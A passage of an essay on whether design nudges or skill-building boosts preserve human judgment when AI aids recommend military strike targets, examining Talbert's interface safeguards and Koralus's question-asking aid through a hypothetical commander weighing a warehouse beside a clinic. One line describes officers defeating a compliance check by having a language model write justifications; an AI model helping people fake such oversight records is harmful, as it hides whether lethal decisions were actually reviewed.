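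Training can also become an excuse for bad design. Herzog and Hertwig note that credit card companies have promoted financial literacy classes, which critics see as a way to avoid regulation. A contractor could similarly answer complaints about a misleading screen by pointing out that the officers had taken a course.

### Where boosts and nudges overlap

Cass Sunstein replied to the distinction by saying that "some of the best nudges are boosts". He meant what he calls educative nudges, such as warnings and nutrition labels. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that these largely overlap with what they call short-term boosts, which help a person only in a particular context. A screen showing "16 of every 100 people flagged are fighters" is a short-term boost. If the next aid shows only "95 per cent accurate", a commander who relied on that line is no better off, while one who learned to build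 the table can build it again.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the intervention and seeing whether the behaviour persists. They allow that a nudge repeated long enough can become a boost by leaving a lasting routine. But bad routines persist too. An officer who has worked for six months with approval as the default may keep approving out of habit after the designer removes that default, and moral deskilling may have made her judgment worse. To find out whether she has gained a competence, the army would have to test her on unfamiliar cases, such as a district with ten times as many fighters.

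People can also learn to nudge themselves. Herzog and Hertwig describe a phone app that makes users wait a few seconds before opening apps they want to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57 per cent less often. A commander who knows she approves too quickly when tired could put a similar delay on her own "approve" button.

### Talbert's safeguards

Talbert would build delays of this kind into targeting for everyone. In one of his safeguards, the aid shows its recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. The score can't anchor that judgment, and she loses no evidence because she sees the score afterwards.

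This is a nudge towards care, although it's firmer than Thaler and Sunstein's definition allows because she can't skip the step. It teaches her nothing by itself. It could become part of a boost if the army later told her which of her first judgments had been right, so that she learned what she tends to miss.

The recommendation can still anchor her, because she sees "weapons store" before she makes her own judgment. Her record would give some indication of whether it does. In the earlier barracks example, the commander and the aid disagreed about 26 of 100 buildings when they judged independently. If her first judgments differ from the aid's on only three of 100, she is probably following it. Hiding the recommendation as well would prevent the anchoring, but she would then have to identify every building herself, which takes longer.

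Talbert also wants challenging a target to be as easy as accepting it. He writes that if questioning a nomination takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. This safeguard is purely a nudge, and its effect would probably disappear with the next redesign. Equal effort would stop the interface from penalising doubt, though no layout is neutral.

Options that take the same number of clicks can still differ in how much work and trouble they cause. If the commander challenges four of her twelve sites and each answer takes ten minutes, she has given her analysts 40 minutes of work, and her superior may resent the delay. Talbert accepts that no interface can preserve judgment in an institution that punishes people for using it.

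His third safeguard has the commander state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at this moment. Because authorisation pauses if she can't, this is a requirement rather than a nudge, though it too is meant to steer her towards care. It could build her skill if a colleague read the sentences and questioned the weak ones.

Talbert's wording may invite weak explanations. "Scored 94, weapons store" explains why a site meets the criteria, but it only repeats what is on the screen. "Launcher in the yard at 05:10, and a small bomb at night should spare the clinic" is evidence that the writer has looked at the photograph and considered the risk to the clinic. An army would probably get more explanations like the second if it also asked for the strongest reason against the strike.

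If recording a first judgment takes 10 seconds and writing the sentence takes 15, the two steps add five minutes to a list of 12 targets, extending the session from 18 minutes to 23. That is a small delay when lives are at stake. But if her headquarters keeps the limit at 90 seconds per target, she has only 65 seconds left for the evidence. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, the safeguards would take longer than the whole review.

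Talbert also expects informal workarounds and "ritualized compliance". An officer could enter "yes" every time to reveal the score, then paste in an old sentence. Headquarters could check for this by removing the site names from twelve of the officer's sentences and asking another officer to match each sentence to its dossier. Someone guessing would get one right on average. Ten correct matches would suggest that the sentences are specific to the sites. But an officer who had read none of the dossiers could still pass this check by having a language model write twelve specific sentences.

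### An aid that asks questions

Talbert's safeguards give the commander a reason to stop and think, but she still has to come up with the right questions. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) wants software to help people do that. He worries that AI aids modelled on nudging will steer people in ever more areas of life, and that if the steering differs for each person, the public will struggle to notice it or object. But he also thinks people without such aids may be overwhelmed by the choices they face.

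He models his alternative on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student considers the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to win her over to a particular view. Often the student can't tell what the tutor thinks.

Koralus bases this on a theory of what reasoning aims at. A judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" if the person would still hold it, by her own standards, no matter which questions from an appropriate range she considered. ("Erotetic" means "to do with questions".) She need not consider them all, which would paralyse her, but she must respond to those that arise. Koralus argues that if a question helps her towards this state, the resulting judgment is her own, even if a machine asked the question. The appropriate range comes from communities of people who seek the truth about a subject, and he calls their shared, evolving sets of questions "inquiry complexes".

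The idea of equilibrium fits authorship well because it allows others to help the commander without making the decision for her. If she would withdraw her approval of Mill Road as soon as somebody asked about the clinic, her judgment is not in equilibrium, however confident she feels.

Questions can also steer people, as Koralus recognises. In his example, a hurried customer of a food delivery service would normally choose fish and vegetables, and would stand by that choice on reflection. A banner asking whether he has seen what is most popular today makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something else. Koralus concludes that asking questions is not enough, and that the system must also aim at the truth. A targeting aid that asked only how soon the target might move would push the commander towards striking.

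For Mill Road, a better aid might prompt the commander to ask what the building next door is, who will be inside it tonight, how old the evidence of weapons is, and what a drone could see tomorrow. Lawyers, intelligence officers and investigators of past strikes could draw up the questions together. The commander should probably write down her own questions before the aid adds any she has missed, because otherwise she may come to rely on it to remind her of the clinic.

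Some of Koralus's design features suit a private citizen better than an officer. He wants users to control their own systems and to have enough privacy to protect freedom of thought. An army can't let a commander remove the questions she dislikes, and investigators need a record of how she reached her decision. If a commander were indifferent to civilians, reaching equilibrium by her own standards would not protect them. Koralus offers an argument and a list of features but doesn't test a working system, so nobody yet knows whether officers would think harder with such an aid or just click through its questions.

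Five questions at 40 seconds each would take 200 seconds per site, or 40 minutes for all twelve sites. In 90 seconds she could consider two questions. A crew facing an incoming missile may have no time for any, and Talbert agrees that some safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence.

In such cases people have to ask their questions beforehand. Koralus observes that someone who has stocked his fridge with care can eat whatever is in it and expect to stand by the choice on reflection. A warship's officers could work through questions about airliners and fishing boats before they sail, and set the limits of their defences accordingly.

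The warehouse on Mill Road isn't going to move, so the commander's headquarters could simply give her more time to ask about the clinic.
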